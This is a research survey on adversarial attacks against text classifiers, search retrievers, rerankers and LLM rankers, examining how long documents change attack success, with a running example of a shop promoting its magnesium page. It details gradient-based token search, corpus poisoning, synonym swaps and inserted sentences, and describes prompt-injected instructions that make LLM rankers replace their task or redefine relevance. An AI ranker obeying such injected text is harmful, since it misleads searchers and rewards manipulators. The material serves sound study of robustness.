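# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and rankers when the input is a long document

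## Text classifiers, rankers and how an attack on them is scored

An adversarial attack on a text system is a deliberate change to a document that makes the system give it the wrong label or the wrong rank in search results. Spam filters, toxic-comment detectors and search engines are vulnerable because whoever writes the email, comment or web page controls the system's input. The attacker can replace words, usually with near-synonyms (word substitution), or add text. The added text is called an insertion, and the document it is added to is the host document.

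Most experiments on these attacks used short texts, such as a film review or a paragraph from a web page. Contracts, scientific papers and many web pages run to thousands of words, and researchers disagree about how the extra length affects an attack. They disagree partly about how the models work and partly about how to score an attack, so this section explains both.

The following example is used throughout. A shop that sells magnesium tablets has a 3,000-word page about sleep on its website, most of it ordinary advice. The owner wants the page to rank first for the search "does magnesium help you sleep". It currently ranks about 60th, and the owner is willing to add a sentence or two.

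### What each system takes in and puts out

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, often with a confidence score for each label. Common examples are sentiment analysis (is this review positive or negative?) and spam detection. A search company might also use a classifier to label a shop's web page as "information" or "advertising". The label depends only on the page, not on a search query or competing documents.

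Ranking means comparing documents, and search engines usually do it in two stages (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*). The first stage picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents, and the second puts those candidates in order.

A dense retriever does the first job. It turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. It computes each vector separately, so the engine can prepare the document vectors before anyone searches. If the shop's page is not among the documents returned, it never reaches the second stage.

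A pointwise reranker takes the query and one candidate document and outputs a relevance score. The engine scores each candidate this way and sorts them by score. A language model can also serve as a pointwise reranker. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to ask the model whether the document is relevant and compute a score from the likelihoods of "yes" and "no". What competitors wrote affects the shop's rank but not its score.

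The other kinds of language-model ranker (LLM ranker) put several documents into one prompt. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, distinguish three:

- A pairwise ranker takes in the query and two documents and names the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 comparisons, which is why the method scales badly.
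- A setwise ranker takes in a small set, four documents in their experiments, and names the most relevant. A sorting algorithm then builds a full ranking out of many such choices, with far fewer requests to the model than the pairwise method needs, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025).
- A listwise ranker takes in a list and puts out the whole list in a new order. Long lists go through in overlapping windows of, say, twenty documents.

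In all three, the shop's text sits in the same prompt as its rivals' text. The owner can therefore insert text instructing the language model how to judge the document. This attack, called an injected instruction, is hardly possible against a conventional reranker.

Some researchers and companies use a language model as a relevance judge. The model reads a query and a passage and gives a grade, commonly from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). It doesn't rank passages, but attacks on it appear in the same literature.

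### What the attacker can see

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. For attacks on text, four levels are more useful, because the black-box label covers attackers in very different positions.

An attacker with full access can compute how each possible edit to the text would change the model's output and choose the most effective one. The shop owner would have this access only if the search engine ran a published model and the owner knew which one. According to NIST, this case is still worth studying mainly because it shows what the worst adversary could do.

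Without that access, the attacker can build a surrogate model. In the procedure Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker sends the target many searches, collects the ranked lists, trains a surrogate to reproduce them, then attacks the surrogate with full access, hoping the attack also works on the target. Attacks transfer less well when the surrogate and target differ in design or training data, an objection that Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) raise against the whole approach in *Led to Mislead*.

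At the third level, the attacker works by trial and error on the target itself. Each attempt uses one model call, meaning one request to the target model. (The literature often calls this a "query", which can be confused with a user's search query.) An attacker who receives confidence scores can see whether a change helped a little, while one who receives only a label can see an effect only when the label flips. Saxena (2020) built *TextDecepter* for the label-only case, arguing that commercial language services return scores but a social network that filters toxic comments does not. Bigdeli and colleagues' attacker sees the order of the results but no scores.

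At the last level, the attacker has no access and writes the text once, then publishes it. Yin and colleagues' fixed injected instructions work this way and are not tuned to the individual document.

Some attacks use more access to the target than their papers state. Bigdeli and colleagues state that their text generator, once trained, needs no further contact with the target. Yet their published procedure for using it inserts each candidate sentence at each position, has the target ranker rank every version, and keeps the best. This is trial and error with model calls, and a long page would need more calls because it has more positions.

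### What counts as success

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. These goals differ so much between studies that two success rates may be barely comparable.

The goal of an attack on a classifier is to change the label it assigns. Saxena also requires the changed text to stay close in meaning to the original, and reports the success rate as the classifier's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy afterwards. A perfect attack therefore scores only as high as the classifier's original accuracy, which was 92.2% on film reviews for one model in the study.

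For a ranker, the loosest goal is any rise in rank. *One Word is Enough* (2026) and Bigdeli and colleagues both count success this way. Success can then mean very little for a document at the bottom of a list, which has almost a thousand documents above it and needs to pass only one. Bigdeli and colleagues took documents that a reranker had placed between 996th and 1000th and added one sentence to each, trying several positions in the text and keeping the best. The success rate was 99.9%, but only 29.1% of the documents reached the top ten. The average gain was 781 places, which still leaves the average document at about 217th, where few users are likely to look. These figures come from the examples they collected to train their generator, and they present them as an upper bound. *One Word is Enough* partly accounts for the effect of starting rank by also reporting success for each band of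 starting ranks.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, set a much stricter goal. Their attacker instead takes a passage that already ranks at the top for a query, inserts an unrelated sentence, and adds the result to the collection. The attack succeeds if the altered passage ranks first or, in a looser version, in the top five. On MiniLM, the same small reranker that Bigdeli and colleagues attacked, inserting one random sentence at the start of the passage gave a success rate of 0.4% for first place and 62.5% for the top five. The top-five rate is much higher because the altered passage can stay in the top five if the insertion lowers its score only a little, but to rank first it must outscore relevant passages that contain no irrelevant sentence. In the shop owner's case, this attack would mean copying a good article about sleep and inserting an advertisement into it.

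In Tamber and Lin's study, "first place" means first in the entire collection for dense retrievers, but first among 100 candidates for rerankers. Relevance judges grade passages rather than rank them, so the study counts an attack as successful if the passage gets the top grade of 3 or, by a looser measure, at least a 2. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave 53.2% of the altered passages a 3 and 97.9% at least a 2.

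Yin and colleagues first run the LLM ranker without an attack, then put the injected instruction into a document it did not choose. The attack succeeds if the ranker now chooses that document over the one other candidate (pairwise) or the three others (setwise and listwise). The success rate excludes unusable answers, which can make a large difference. In an earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues repeated, one model's listwise rate of 94.9% was based on 243 successes among only 256 usable answers, while other models gave around 4,000.

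Other studies score attacks at a later stage or use a different measure. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures how many helpful documents a harmful one outranks on average. Where a language model writes an answer from the search results, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the answer is the one the attacker chose. A well-ranked document may still not reach the language model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) followed attacked documents through a reranker and found that one attack often left its document between sixth and tenth place, so a system that passes on only the top five results would discard it.

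Suppose the owner's new sentence lifts the shop's page from 60th place to 7th. Whether the attack worked depends on who is counting:

| Goal | Used by | Page rises from 60th to 7th |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in rank | *One Word is Enough*; Bigdeli and colleagues | Success |
| Top ten | Bigdeli and colleagues | Success |
| Top five | Tamber and Lin | Failure |
| First place | Tamber and Lin | Failure |
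| Preference over the rivals in the same prompt | Yin and colleagues | Depends on the rivals |
| Attacker's answer in the final text | *ReliabilityRAG* | Unknown; the page may never reach the model |

Other metrics measure the harm to the person searching. The most common is nDCG@10, which rates the quality of the top ten results from 0 to 1. Each result gets credit according to how relevant human assessors judged it, and the credit shrinks with position. In the usual version, a result in third place gets half the credit it would get in first, and one in tenth place gets a little under 30%. The score is the total credit divided by the total for the best possible ordering. If ten equally relevant pages filled the list, the score would be 1. If the shop's page were irrelevant and took first place, pushing the others down and the last one out, the score would fall to about 0.78.

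nDCG@10 can stay the same when an attack succeeds, because moving one irrelevant document above another doesn't change the score. It can also fall much further than any single attacker could make it fall. Yin and colleagues saw it drop from 0.73 to 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, when they put the injected instruction into every irrelevant candidate at once.

### How long is long?

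Studies give document lengths in words and model limits in tokens. A token is the unit a language model reads. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word breaks into several. In English, 100 words make very roughly 130 tokens.

In this literature, a film review counts as a long document. Reviews in the IMDB collection, a standard test for classifiers, average 215 words according to Saxena, against 20 for the other review collection in the same study. Documents in the ranking collections are of similar length. Yin and colleagues give averages of 56 words for the web passages of MS MARCO (the most widely used collection), 161 for a set of biomedical texts and 292 for a set of arguments, the highest average they report. They cut inputs at 8,000 tokens, far above the average document length in any of these sets.

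BERT, a 2018 language model that many classifiers and rerankers are built on, accepts at most 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. An average IMDB review fits within that limit, but the shop's page is about 3,900 tokens, and what happens to the text past the limit depends on the system around the model. Current language models accept many thousands of tokens and could process the whole page.

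If the owner adds a 15-word sentence, it would make up about 21% of the resulting text in an average MS MARCO passage, 6.5% in an average IMDB review and 0.5% on the shop's page. The inserted share is this fraction, strictly measured in tokens rather than words.

Length might weaken an attack, because an inserted sentence makes up a smaller share of a longer document and may lose influence, an effect called dilution. Length might also help the attacker, who has more places to put the sentence and more words to alter. Researchers have proposed both explanations, mostly to account for their own results, but either effect could instead come from the test itself. Collections of long documents usually differ from collections of short ones in subject and style as well as length, and a reranker that stops at its 512th token reads only the first 512 tokens of a long document.

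## How adversarial text is written and put into a document

The shop owner could publish a new page written only to match the search, or edit the existing page about sleep. A new page has no host document, so no other text dilutes the adversarial part. On an edited page, each added sentence sits among 3,000 words that the owner wants to keep. Some of the highest success rates in this literature come from attacks that add new documents, and they are poor evidence of what one sentence can do inside a long page. Tamber and Lin's attack is a mixed case because the document it adds is an altered copy of an existing passage, which serves as its host.

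### Choosing tokens by gradient

Several attacks on rankers are based on HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers. The attacker needs full access to a model, either the target or a surrogate, and improves the adversarial text one token at a time. HotFlip estimates the effect of each possible replacement, because testing them all at a single position would mean running the model about 30,000 times, once for each token in BERT's vocabulary.

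Inside the model, each token is a vector called an embedding. The gradient of the model's score shows how the score would change if that vector moved slightly in any direction. If the current token has the embedding $e$ and a candidate replacement has the embedding $e'$, the estimated effect of the swap is

$$\text{change in score} \approx (e' - e)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e}\,\text{score}$$

This first-order approximation treats the score as changing at a constant rate between the two embeddings. The term with $e$ is the same for every candidate, so the best replacement is the token with the largest $e'^{\top}\nabla_{e}\,\text{score}$. One forward and backward pass through the model gives the gradient, and one matrix multiplication then ranks the whole vocabulary. The estimate is good for small changes to the embedding, but swapping a token is a large change, so attackers often run the model on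 the leading candidates before choosing one. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Order-Disorder* for the 50 best candidates at each position.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used this search to write entirely new passages, an attack they call corpus poisoning. Their targets were dense retrievers, and they wanted each passage to come up for many different searches. They therefore averaged the estimate over a set $Q$ of training queries. For the token at position $i$ of an adversarial passage $a$, the chosen replacement from the vocabulary $V$ is

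$$\arg\max_{t' \in V}\; \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} e_{t'}^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_{t_i}}\, \text{sim}(q, a)$$

where sim is the similarity between the query's vector and the passage's vector. They started from a random passage, repeated the step 5,000 times at randomly chosen positions, and ended with 50 tokens of near-gibberish. To cover more subjects, they sorted the training queries into groups and wrote one passage for each group.

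An attack counted as successful on a query if at least one adversarial passage appeared in the top 20 results. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with 2.6 million Wikipedia passages, a single adversarial passage succeeded on 84.2% of test queries against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled examples. Against a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, one passage succeeded on 0.5% of queries and 50 passages succeeded on 80.9%. The attack was less effective against three other retrievers, where 50 passages succeeded on 18.8% to 34.3% of queries. With 500 passages, it succeeded on at least half of the queries against every retriever.

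This attack requires full access to the model being attacked. Passages written for one version of Contriever succeeded on under 0.5% of queries against the other, and they had no effect on BM25, the standard keyword-matching method. The attack did carry over to new subject matter, as fifty passages written for Natural Questions and added to a collection of financial texts fooled the same Contriever model on 94.1% of queries.

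Zhong and colleagues' attack doesn't insert text into a host document, but they varied the length of the adversarial passage. The attack's success rate against the MS MARCO version of Contriever was 63.5% with 10 tokens, 81.6% with 20 and 79.2% with 100. Extra length didn't dilute the attack because the search had optimised every token.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the shop owner's position, Zhong and colleagues fixed a sentence of misinformation at the start of the passage and let the search change only the rest. Against the original Contriever, success with one passage fell from 84.2% to 11.7%, and with ten passages from 98.1% to 59.6%. The search also started from blanks instead of natural text in the part it could change, but that explains little of the drop, since ten passages that started entirely as blanks still reached 95.8%. Keeping even one sentence that doesn't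 help the attack seems to make it much less successful, at least against this retriever.

An attack called Brittle-BERT uses the same search to add up to 12 tokens to the front of an existing document. Chen, He and colleagues (2023) tested it on MS MARCO passages in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, using a surrogate that closely copied the target model. The attack moved 81.3% of the passages ranked 51st to 100th into the top ten. The inserted text was an obvious jumble of word fragments, and producing 5,000 attacked passages took nearly 800 hours on one graphics processor. Each step of the search runs the model on both the document and the inserted text, so a longer document makes each step slower, up to the model's input limit.

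### Replacing words through a surrogate

PRADA adds no text. It swaps words in the document for near-synonyms, as TextFooler does against classifiers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, assumed an attacker who sees the order of the search results but no scores. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the target many queries and collects the ranked lists. For each query, the first of 100 results counts as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant. The attacker trains a BERT surrogate on these labels.
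2. The surrogate's gradients show which tokens in the document have the most influence on its rank. The attacker selects the top 50 in a document, or the top 20 in a passage.
3. The attacker shifts the embeddings of those tokens in the direction that should raise the document. For each word, the attacker then picks the synonym whose embedding is closest to the shifted one.
4. The attacker makes the swaps one at a time and asks the target to rank the document after each. A swap stays only if the document rises.

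The choice of which words to replace mattered less than how they were replaced. With randomly chosen words, the success rate on documents fell from 96.7% to 86.1%. It fell to 39.6% when Wu and colleagues skipped the synonym list and the checks on the target and used the nearest word in the surrogate's embedding space. Step 4 needs up to 50 model calls for a document. These are easy to make in a laboratory, but the shop owner would have to republish the page and wait for the search engine to process it each time.

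The main results are success rates of 96.7% on the MS MARCO document collection, where the average length is 1,129 words, and 91.4% on MS MARCO passages, which average 58 words. Success means any rise in rank for a text that started between 11th and 100th place. The attacked documents were probably much shorter than 1,129 words, so these results may not show that the attack works on full documents, or that it works better on them than on passages. Several comparison methods in the same experiment always replaced 50 words, which Wu and colleagues report as 13.0% of the document. That implies a typical length of about 385 words, close to the most that BERT can read.

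The experiment may have cut the documents to fit BERT, or the attacked documents may have been short. Averaging percentages also gives short documents extra weight. The same calculation for passages gives about 82 words instead of 58. On these figures, the attacked documents were about five times as long as the attacked passages, rather than the twenty times suggested by the published averages.

A second problem with the comparison is that documents had a budget of 50 tokens and passages only 20. PRADA used only part of each budget, changing roughly 15 words in a document and 6 in a passage, based on the reported percentages. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did worse on passages because passages offer few important words to choose from. In contrast, overwriting part of the text with repeated query words succeeded more often on passages (99.5%) than on documents (93.1%).

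PRADA also looks weaker under a stricter test. When Chen and colleagues ran it on MS MARCO passages that started in 51st to 100th place, 77.9% rose, but only 3.5% reached the top ten. The shop's page starts at about 60th, so it would probably climb a little but not reach the top ten.

### A short trigger at the front

A trigger is a short string that the attacker optimises to push a model towards a chosen output. *Order-Disorder* introduces PAT (Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger), a method that puts a six-word trigger at the front of a passage. The attacker again needs only ranked lists from the target. The surrogate learns from pairs of results for the same query, with the higher-ranked one labelled as better, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether either is relevant.

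PAT writes the trigger one word at a time. For each position, it uses a language model to generate words that fit what comes before, and uses the surrogate's gradients to favour words that would help the trigger compete with the "anchor", the text of the top three results. It then scores each partial trigger on its relevance to the query according to the surrogate, how natural the wording is, and how plausibly it follows on from the passage. It keeps the ten best partial triggers and extends each by another word.

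Liu and colleagues tried this on the five lowest-ranked passages out of 1,000 for each of 100 sampled queries. Against MiniLM, 92.2% of the passages rose and 15.2% reached the top 100. Against a large BERT ranker, 93.8% rose and 21.6% reached the top 100. The paper's introduction gives higher figures, nearly 98% and nearly 40%, but in its results the method reaches similar figures only without one or both of the constraints that make the trigger read naturally. Pasting the search query at the front took about 90% of the passages into the top 100, but is much easier to spot.

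PAT's computing time should hardly depend on the host's length, because the published formulas for the search score the trigger almost on its own. They use the host only to check that the trigger fits with it, so the search never tests whether the trigger still works when a long text follows it. This omission may do little harm in a 58-word passage, where the six trigger words make up about 9% of the result, but they would make up only 0.2% of the shop's page.

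### Sentences that fit the page

Chen and colleagues' own method, IDEM, produces ordinary sentences instead of optimised strings. It uses BART, a 2019 language model that fills in blanks. The attacker gives BART the search query, then a blank, then the host document, and BART fills the blank with a sentence that connects the two. For the shop, it might write that many people take magnesium in the evening to help them sleep. The method collects up to 500 such sentences of no more than 12 words each. This stage doesn't use a ranker, so a poor surrogate can't make the sentences worse.

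The ranker comes in at the merging step. IDEM tries each sentence at every gap in the host, including the start and the end, and gives each version a score:

$$\text{merging score} = \alpha \times \text{coherence} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the surrogate's score for the whole altered document. Coherence is scored by a version of BERT trained to predict whether one text follows another. For a sentence inserted in the middle of the host, coherence is the average of the scores for the joins before and after it. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between relevance and coherence. Chen and colleagues used 0.5 for passages initially ranked between 51st and 100th, and 0.1 for those at the very bottom, which need more help with relevance.

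With a surrogate trained on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries, the best version of IDEM moved 87.4% of the passages ranked 51st to 100th into the top ten, and 54.3% of those ranked 996th to 1,000th. The rates dropped to 65.3% and 29.1% with a surrogate trained only on other data. Pasting the query at the front of the passage did almost as well as the best version of IDEM, with rates of 86.9% and 47.8%, so IDEM's main advantage for the attacker is that its added text is harder to spot. The added sentence makes up about 17% of an average MS MARCO passage, and Chen and colleagues name the lack of tests on longer documents as a limitation.

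EMPRA uses a similar merging step but gets its sentences from the host itself. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, start by turning each sentence of the document into a vector. They then move the vector towards an "anchor", which can be the query, the top-ranked document or the most similar sentence in that document. With $E(S)$ for the sentence's vector and $E(A)$ for the anchor's, each small move is

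$$E(S)^{(t+1)} = E(S)^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \text{clip}\big(\nabla \cos(E(S)^{(t)}, E(A)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the two vectors more similar, $\eta$ is the step size, and the clipping limits each step so that the sentence keeps some of its original meaning. After each step, another model turns the vector back into words. After 25 rounds, a sentence about bedtime routines might become one about taking magnesium at bedtime. EMPRA then adds the best of the new sentences to the host and leaves the original sentences in place.

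EMPRA moved 95.6% of MS MARCO passages ranked 51st to 100th into the top ten, along with 64.9% of those ranked 996th to 1,000th. It writes its sentences without a surrogate, but its results still depend on the scoring model that chooses among them, although Bigdeli and colleagues present the method as independent of any surrogate. For these two figures, the scoring model was trained on the target's own rankings. With four generic models that had never seen the target's output, the rates were 74.3–85.2% and 35.1–47.6%. EMPRA still did better than IDEM with the same generic scorer, so the gain over IDEM seems real, but only for passages.

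### Mixed edits and single words

Each of the methods so far edits text at a single scale. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines edits at three scales. Its system can swap a word using PRADA, rewrite a phrase using a method borrowed from attacks on classifiers, or replace a sentence with a PAT trigger. Because there are so many possible combinations, the system uses trial and error against a surrogate model to learn which edits to make and in what order.

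After each edit, the system receives a reward of −1 if the surrogate's relevance score falls. Otherwise the reward is the rise in relevance divided by the number of words changed, plus a bonus for naturalness, which ChatGPT judges. Without that division, the system would tend to replace whole sentences, since large edits usually have large effects. The edits continue until the number of changed words reaches a fixed limit. The limit doesn't depend on the document's length, so the edits can change a smaller share of a longer document.

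Liu and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of web documents, MS MARCO Document and ClueWeb09-B, and reported higher success rates than for attacks at a single scale. PRADA's test also used MS MARCO Document, but its results suggest that using a document collection doesn't guarantee that the attacked text is long, because its length depends on how much of each document the ranker took as input.

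At the other extreme, *One Word is Enough* limits the edit to a single word. One added word would be 1.7% of an average MS MARCO passage and 0.03% of the shop's page. Trying different words doesn't have to take more work on a longer page, although there are more places to put one. The study counts any rise in rank as a success, and a small increase in score is enough for that when competing documents have nearly equal scores. A high success rate therefore doesn't rule out strong dilution, because one word could raise a long page's score much less and still move it up a place.

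### Text from large language models

A large language model can write adversarial text without gradients. As a comparison for EMPRA, Bigdeli and colleagues asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to alter each passage so that it would rank higher while keeping its content and structure. The edits moved 65.0% of the passages ranked 51st to 100th into the top ten, and 28.7% of those from the bottom. This was far better than PRADA or PAT did on the same passages, even though the attacker needs no knowledge of the target and makes only one request per passage.

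CRAFT, the attack in *Led to Mislead*, trains a language model to write text that raises a document's rank. Its merging step is like IDEM's but uses the target ranker instead of a surrogate. As a result, nearly all of its training examples rose in rank, though fewer than a third reached the top ten.

### Injected instructions

In all of the attacks above, the attacker tries to make a document look more relevant. An attacker can instead inject an instruction to change how an LLM ranker handles the document, with either of two aims.

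An attacker may try to replace the task by inserting an instruction to stop comparing the documents and name the attacker's document as the answer. In the shop owner's case, this instruction wouldn't need to mention sleep or magnesium. The attacker may instead try to redefine relevance by inserting a new test for it that the attacker's document is certain to pass. The model would still rank the documents, so it would appear to be working normally, and its output might even include reasons for its choice.

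Neither kind requires a surrogate or a search. Fixed wording like Yin and colleagues' takes the same effort to use in a 50-word passage as in a 3,000-word page. The effect of document length is harder to predict for an instruction than for an ordinary sentence. A sentence about magnesium has to improve the model's overall judgment of the page, and the rest of the page weakens its effect. An instruction works if the model follows it, which might depend less on the amount of surrounding text.

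### How the work grows with the page

The table compares the search on a four-sentence passage with the search on the shop's page, assuming the page's 3,000 words make 200 sentences. The figures follow from the published procedures and assume 500 candidate sentences for IDEM and three anchors for EMPRA.

| Method | Four-sentence passage | 200-sentence page | Model calls to the target during the search |
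|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Up to 20 swaps | Up to 50 swaps | One per swap |
| PAT | One six-word trigger | One six-word trigger | None |
| IDEM | 2,500 versions | 100,500 versions | None |
| EMPRA | 60 versions | 120,600 versions | None |
| CRAFT, per candidate sentence | 5 versions | 201 versions | One per version |
| Injected instruction | One fixed text | One fixed text | None |

The number of versions grows fastest for EMPRA, roughly with the square of the page's length, because a longer page has both more sentences to rework and more gaps to put them in. The smaller version of IDEM, with 100 candidates, took 11.3 hours for 5,000 passages, or about eight seconds each. Forty times as many positions would raise that to about five or six minutes, plus extra time because each version is longer, which is still manageable for an owner with one page to promote. The main constraint is the number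 of calls to the target, since testing 201 versions of a page means publishing and waiting 201 times.

Long pages also exceed the input limits of the tools that IDEM and EMPRA use. Both methods check coherence by giving BERT all the text before and after a join, and the shop's page is far over BERT's 512-token limit. IDEM's surrogates have the same limit, and PAT's surrogate was trained on query and passage pairs cut to 256 tokens. An attacker could check only the sentences on either side of each join and use a surrogate that accepts longer texts. These changes are easy, but the published success rates for all three methods come from passages and don't show how well the changed versions would work.

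## The case that long documents weaken inserted text

A model's output depends on the rest of the document as well as the inserted sentence. If the sentence's influence shrinks with its share of the text, the success rates measured on passages are much higher than an attack would achieve on a page as long as the shop's.

### Dilution in a simple retriever

The argument is easiest to state for a dense retriever that gives each token a vector and averages these vectors to represent the document. Let $h$ be the average vector of the host's tokens and $a$ the average vector of the inserted tokens, both scaled to length 1. If $f$ is the inserted share, the document's vector is

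$$d = (1-f)\,h + f\,a$$

The retriever compares $d$ with the query's vector $q$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the host has nothing to do with the search, so $h$ is at right angles to $q$, and the insertion matches the search perfectly, so $a = q$. The host then contributes nothing to the product of $q$ and $d$, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of $d$:

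$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q^{\top} d}{\lVert d \rVert} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{(1-f)^2 + f^2}}$$

Inserting 20 tokens, about the length of the shop owner's sentence, gives a similarity of 0.24 in a 100-token document and 0.01 in a 2,000-token one. To reach 0.24 in the longer document, the attacker would need to insert 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

The shop's page is about sleep, so it already has some similarity $c$ to the search. Inserted text that matches the search perfectly and makes up a small share $f$ of the page raises the similarity by approximately $f(1-c^2)$. The rise is still proportional to $f$, so the same sentence has about half the effect in a page twice as long.

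The formula also assumes that the host's tokens all point the same way. In a document that covers many subjects, they point in different directions and partly cancel in the average. With $k$ inserted tokens and $m$ host tokens, the formula above equals $k/\sqrt{m^2+k^2}$. If the host's tokens are all at right angles to one another, the similarity is $k/\sqrt{m+k^2}$, which falls much more slowly as the host grows. The table shows the effect of 20 inserted tokens under each assumption.

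| Document length in tokens | Inserted share | Similarity, unrelated host on one subject | Similarity, unrelated host on many subjects | Rise in similarity, host already at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.128 |
| 500 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.006 |
| 3,920 (the shop's page) | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

Inserted text has less effect in longer documents in every column, but how much less depends on the host document. A page devoted to sleep is closer to the one-subject case. A rise of 0.003 might still move the page above a few others with nearly equal scores, but probably not from 60th place to first.

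A similar argument applies to classifiers. Suppose each host token adds $r$ points of evidence for the right label and each inserted token adds $w$ points for the wrong one. The label flips when $fw$ exceeds $(1-f)r$, which means

$$f > \frac{r}{r+w}$$

If an inserted token carries nine times as much evidence as a host token, the attacker's tokens must make up more than 10% of the document. That is just over 10 tokens in a 100-token review, but just over 200 in a 2,000-token document. The condition is the same whether the classifier averages the evidence or adds it up.

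These are simplified models. Real encoders mix tokens by attention, which gives each token a weight that depends on the other tokens, so 1% of the tokens can receive much more than 1% of the weight. Even when a retriever averages its token vectors at the end, attention has already changed them. Some systems, such as those that score each passage separately and keep the highest score, don't average over the whole document.

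One experiment with real models fits the prediction that influence grows with the inserted share. Tamber and Lin inserted the search query once, twice or three times at the start of random web passages. For a six-word query in an average passage, the inserted share would be about 9%, 17% and 24%. With the retriever BGE-base, the altered passage ranked first in 0.4%, 9.3% and 17.5% of attempts. With the reranker MonoT5-base, the rates were 7.6%, 23.1% and 29.3%, and the other seven retrievers and rerankers followed the same pattern. However, the experiment varied the size of the insertion and not the length of the original passage, so the rates might have risen because the query was repeated, not because it made up more of the text.

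### LLM rankers on five collections

In February 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed dilution as an explanation for their results. They had tested both kinds of injected instruction, those that replace the ranking task and those that redefine relevance, on documents from five collections.

The study used 4,096 test cases for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and collection. Each case contained two or four documents with different grades of relevance to the same search. The pairwise tests presented each pair in both orders so that a model's bias toward the first or second document would not distort the result. The study covered models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama families with up to 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4.1-mini and the older Flan-T5.

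The collections fell into the following order, although individual models sometimes departed from it:

| Collection | Type of search | Average length in words | Order of attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | People, places and things | 49.7 | Highest |
| MS MARCO (TREC-DL) | Web search | 56.0 | 2nd |
| TREC-COVID | Biomedical research | 160.8 | 3rd |
| Touché-2020 | Arguments | 292.4 | 4th |
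| SciFact | Fact-checking | 213.6 | Lowest |

Yin and colleagues suggest that an instruction may attract more of the model's attention in a short document because it makes up a larger part of the text. They point out that attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, which has the shortest documents, and less often on Touché than on TREC-COVID. Both Touché and TREC-COVID grade relevance on several levels, but Touché's documents are almost twice as long.

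Only SciFact is out of place. If length had no effect, chance would produce an order at least this close to shortest-first about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). The main problem with the inference, rather than chance, is that the collections differ in much more than length.

For example, Yin and colleagues think SciFact is harder to attack because it has only two grades of relevance, while TREC-DL and Touché have three or four. The test picks documents from different grades, so SciFact's candidate sets are less varied. They don't explain why less variety would make the attack harder. One possibility is that with several grades the attacked document is often only slightly less relevant than its best rival, while in SciFact it is usually irrelevant, so the attack has a larger difference in relevance to overcome. If grading can outweigh the 79-word difference in length between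 SciFact and Touché, it may also have influenced the order of the other collections.

SciFact was the most resistant collection in the other study but among the most vulnerable in Tamber and Lin's. They inserted the search query once at the start of a random passage and ranked the result with MonoT5-large. The passage came first for 4.2% of web searches from TREC-DL 2019 and 85.2% of SciFact searches. The random passages came from MS MARCO in both cases, so their length can't explain the gap. Tamber and Lin suggest that the form of the search might, because SciFact's searches are complete scientific claims.

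The effect that Yin and colleagues attribute mainly to length and grading is also small. The models' average success rates were only slightly lower on the four specialised collections than on TREC-DL, even though the average document length across the four is 179 words, more than three times that of MS MARCO. (One of the four, DBpedia, has shorter documents than MS MARCO.) A model's success rate on TREC-DL also correlated very strongly with its rate on the specialised collections (0.969). Success seems to depend much more on the model than on the collection.

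A small difference in success rates doesn't rule out dilution, because some of the rates were close to 100%. In pairwise tests on TREC-DL 2019, Llama-3.3-70B chose the attacked document every time when the inserted instruction replaced the task. An instruction that strong could lose much of its influence in a longer document and still work. Dilution would show up sooner with weaker attacks or with models that resist more often.

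The same study offers another way to check the explanation. A pairwise prompt contains two documents and a setwise prompt contains four, so the instruction sits in about twice as much candidate text while its host stays the same length. Yin and colleagues themselves suggest that surrounding text dilutes an instruction less in a pairwise prompt. These are some of their success rates on TREC-DL 2019:

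| Model | Replace the task: two documents | Replace the task: four documents | Redefine relevance: two documents | Redefine relevance: four documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 87.2% | 8.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 94.9% | 71.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The instruction that replaces the task worked less well with four documents than with two for all eight models in this part of the study, as dilution would predict. But the instruction that redefines relevance worked far better with four documents on some models. Choosing the best of four is a different task from choosing between two, so this isn't a clean test either. It does show that extra text in the prompt doesn't consistently weaken inserted instructions.

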